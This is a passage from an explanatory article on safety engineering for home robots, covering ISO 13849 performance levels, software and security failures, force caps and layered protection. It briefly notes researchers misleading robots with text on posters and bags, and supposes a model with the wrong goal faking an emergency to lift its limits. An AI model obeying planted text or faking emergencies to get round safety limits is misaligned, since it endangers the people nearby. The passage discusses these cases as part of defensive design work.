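| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Engineers reach the higher levels with reliable parts, automatic tests and duplication. If two separate channels can each stop the arm, one can still stop it when the other breaks.

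An engineer chooses a level by asking how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. Lundteigen gives the example of a saw that must stop when someone opens its door. The injury could be fatal and the operator sometimes has to open the door, but they can see the cutter and have room to get away, so Lundteigen arrives at level d.

A gripper that could crush a toddler's hand would need level e, because the injury is permanent, the toddler is often nearby and can't pull a trapped hand free. If a weaker motor makes a bruise the worst possible injury, the same method gives level c, which allows a failure rate up to 30 times higher. Reducing the hazard makes the remaining protection cheaper to build. ISO 10218 similarly accepts less reliable safety functions on its smallest class of robot.

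### Bugs and break-ins

These rates describe parts that wear out or break at random. Engineers can test many relays, count the failures, and predict how often the next batch will fail. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, contrasts such failures with systematic faults, which are present from the design stage. Software bugs make up a large proportion of these faults.

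Unlike a worn part, a software bug causes the same failure every time the right conditions occur, in every robot with that software. Suppose 10,000 robots each work two hours a day, with a safety function that fails dangerously at the highest rate level d allows. That would be about seven dangerous failures a year across all of them. One bad update to the safety software could disable the function in all 10,000 overnight, and the seven-a-year figure doesn't account for that risk.

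The standard requires planning, reviews and tests to prevent bugs, and these become stricter at higher levels. But DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the insurers' umbrella association, notes that the standard has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A guardrail that relies on a neural network therefore doesn't qualify for level d just because the computer it runs on is reliable.

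Failure rates describe break-ins even less well. If two channels fail independently, each once in 1,000 emergencies, both will fail in one emergency in a million. But an intruder who can change the software in one channel can probably change it in the other, so the second channel adds almost no protection against break-ins. ISO acknowledges that security problems can affect safety functions, but its standard gives no specific measures against them.

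The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks warrant it. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must record changes to its software, and the log of safety software versions must go back five years. A log helps investigators after an injury but doesn't prevent one. The regulation also may not cover home robots.

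Owners can undermine a robot's safety functions as much as intruders can. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of the standard requires designers to minimise people's motivation to defeat a safety function. For a home robot, that mostly means avoiding needless stops.

### Moving protection into hardware

Sinha and colleagues ask whether safety can move from software into the robot's hardware, and call this an important open question. They favour soft materials, which reduce the harm when control fails. But their specific proposals for resisting attacks mostly protect information. Cameras could authenticate their images so that the robot rejects edited ones, and hardware watermarks could expose fake sensor readings. Other devices could detect tampering before it affects the AI model.

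An authenticated camera would stop an attacker from editing a warning sign out of the image, but not from sticking a misleading sign on the wall, because the image of that sign is genuine. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which researchers misled real robots with text on posters and bags. A weak motor protects people against both attacks, but only from injuries that a strong motor would be needed to cause.

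Hardware also determines what a robot can notice. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that serves spoiled milk because it can't smell. Such a robot couldn't smell a gas leak either. Better reasoning wouldn't help it detect the leak, but a cheap gas detector would.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they could stop a robot from putting out a fire or catching a falling person. ElMallah and colleagues cite figures showing that more than one in four adults over 65 fall each year, so the second case is realistic. Suppose a 70 kg person's legs give way and a robot catches them after they have dropped 20 cm. To stop them within the next 30 cm, the robot has to hold them with an average force of about 1,140 N. That is eight times the sustained limit for the chest, so a force cap would prevent the rescue.

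The kitchen robot can carry only 1 kg, so it could not catch a falling adult even without a cap. A robot strong enough to do so would have that strength during all its other tasks, including fetching pills, and the catch might break the person's ribs. A grab rail is better protection against falls in most homes.

The objection is stronger for fires. Covering a burning pan with a lid takes almost no force, but a scope list that bans hot pans would forbid it. If the designer allowed an exception in emergencies, an intruder, or a model with the wrong goal, would only have to fake an emergency to remove the limit. A safer exception would permit one extra action, such as putting on the lid, and leave the caps on force and speed in place. An extinguisher built into the cooker hood would put out the fire without the robot.

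### How much time each layer has

The layers of protection differ in how quickly they can act. A blow to the chest peaks after about 19 milliseconds, so only the arm's design and speed can soften it. A knife moving at 0.25 m/s goes in slowly enough for a fast safety controller to stop the arm. A person pushed off balance by the robot on the top step is falling within about a second. The robot has almost no chance of undoing the push, so the best protection is to keep the robot away from the stairs.

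Slower hazards leave time for judgement. The guardrail CORE, which was too slow to protect a hand under a kettle, could process about 40 images in the 170 seconds before the oil ignites, and there would also be time to phone the owner. An unlit burner in a sealed kitchen leaves hours to intervene, as do some medicines.

Design can therefore prevent most crushing, heavy blows and releases of unlit gas. Guardrails have to handle hazards that depend on the scene, such as smoke from a pan, a child beside the kettle or a pill bottle within a toddler's reach. People are most useful for slow decisions that need facts the robot can't see, such as whether a patient has already had a dose. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks for help too often can overwhelm its supervisors, so design and guardrails also have to limit the number of questions it asks.

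The layers multiply each other's effect. If a robot with CORE met one dangerous situation a week, the guardrail would fail about seven times a year. If changes to the robot and the house removed nine out of ten of those situations, it would fail less than once a year. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the remaining situations tend to be ones nobody foresaw, and a guardrail may do worse on them.

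People may need a robot most in homes where supervision is weakest. Someone who lives alone and can't get to the kitchen, for example, has nobody to check on smoke from a pan. If the robot can't tell whether the oil is about to burn, it needs a hob that switches itself off or someone who answers the phone in under three minutes.
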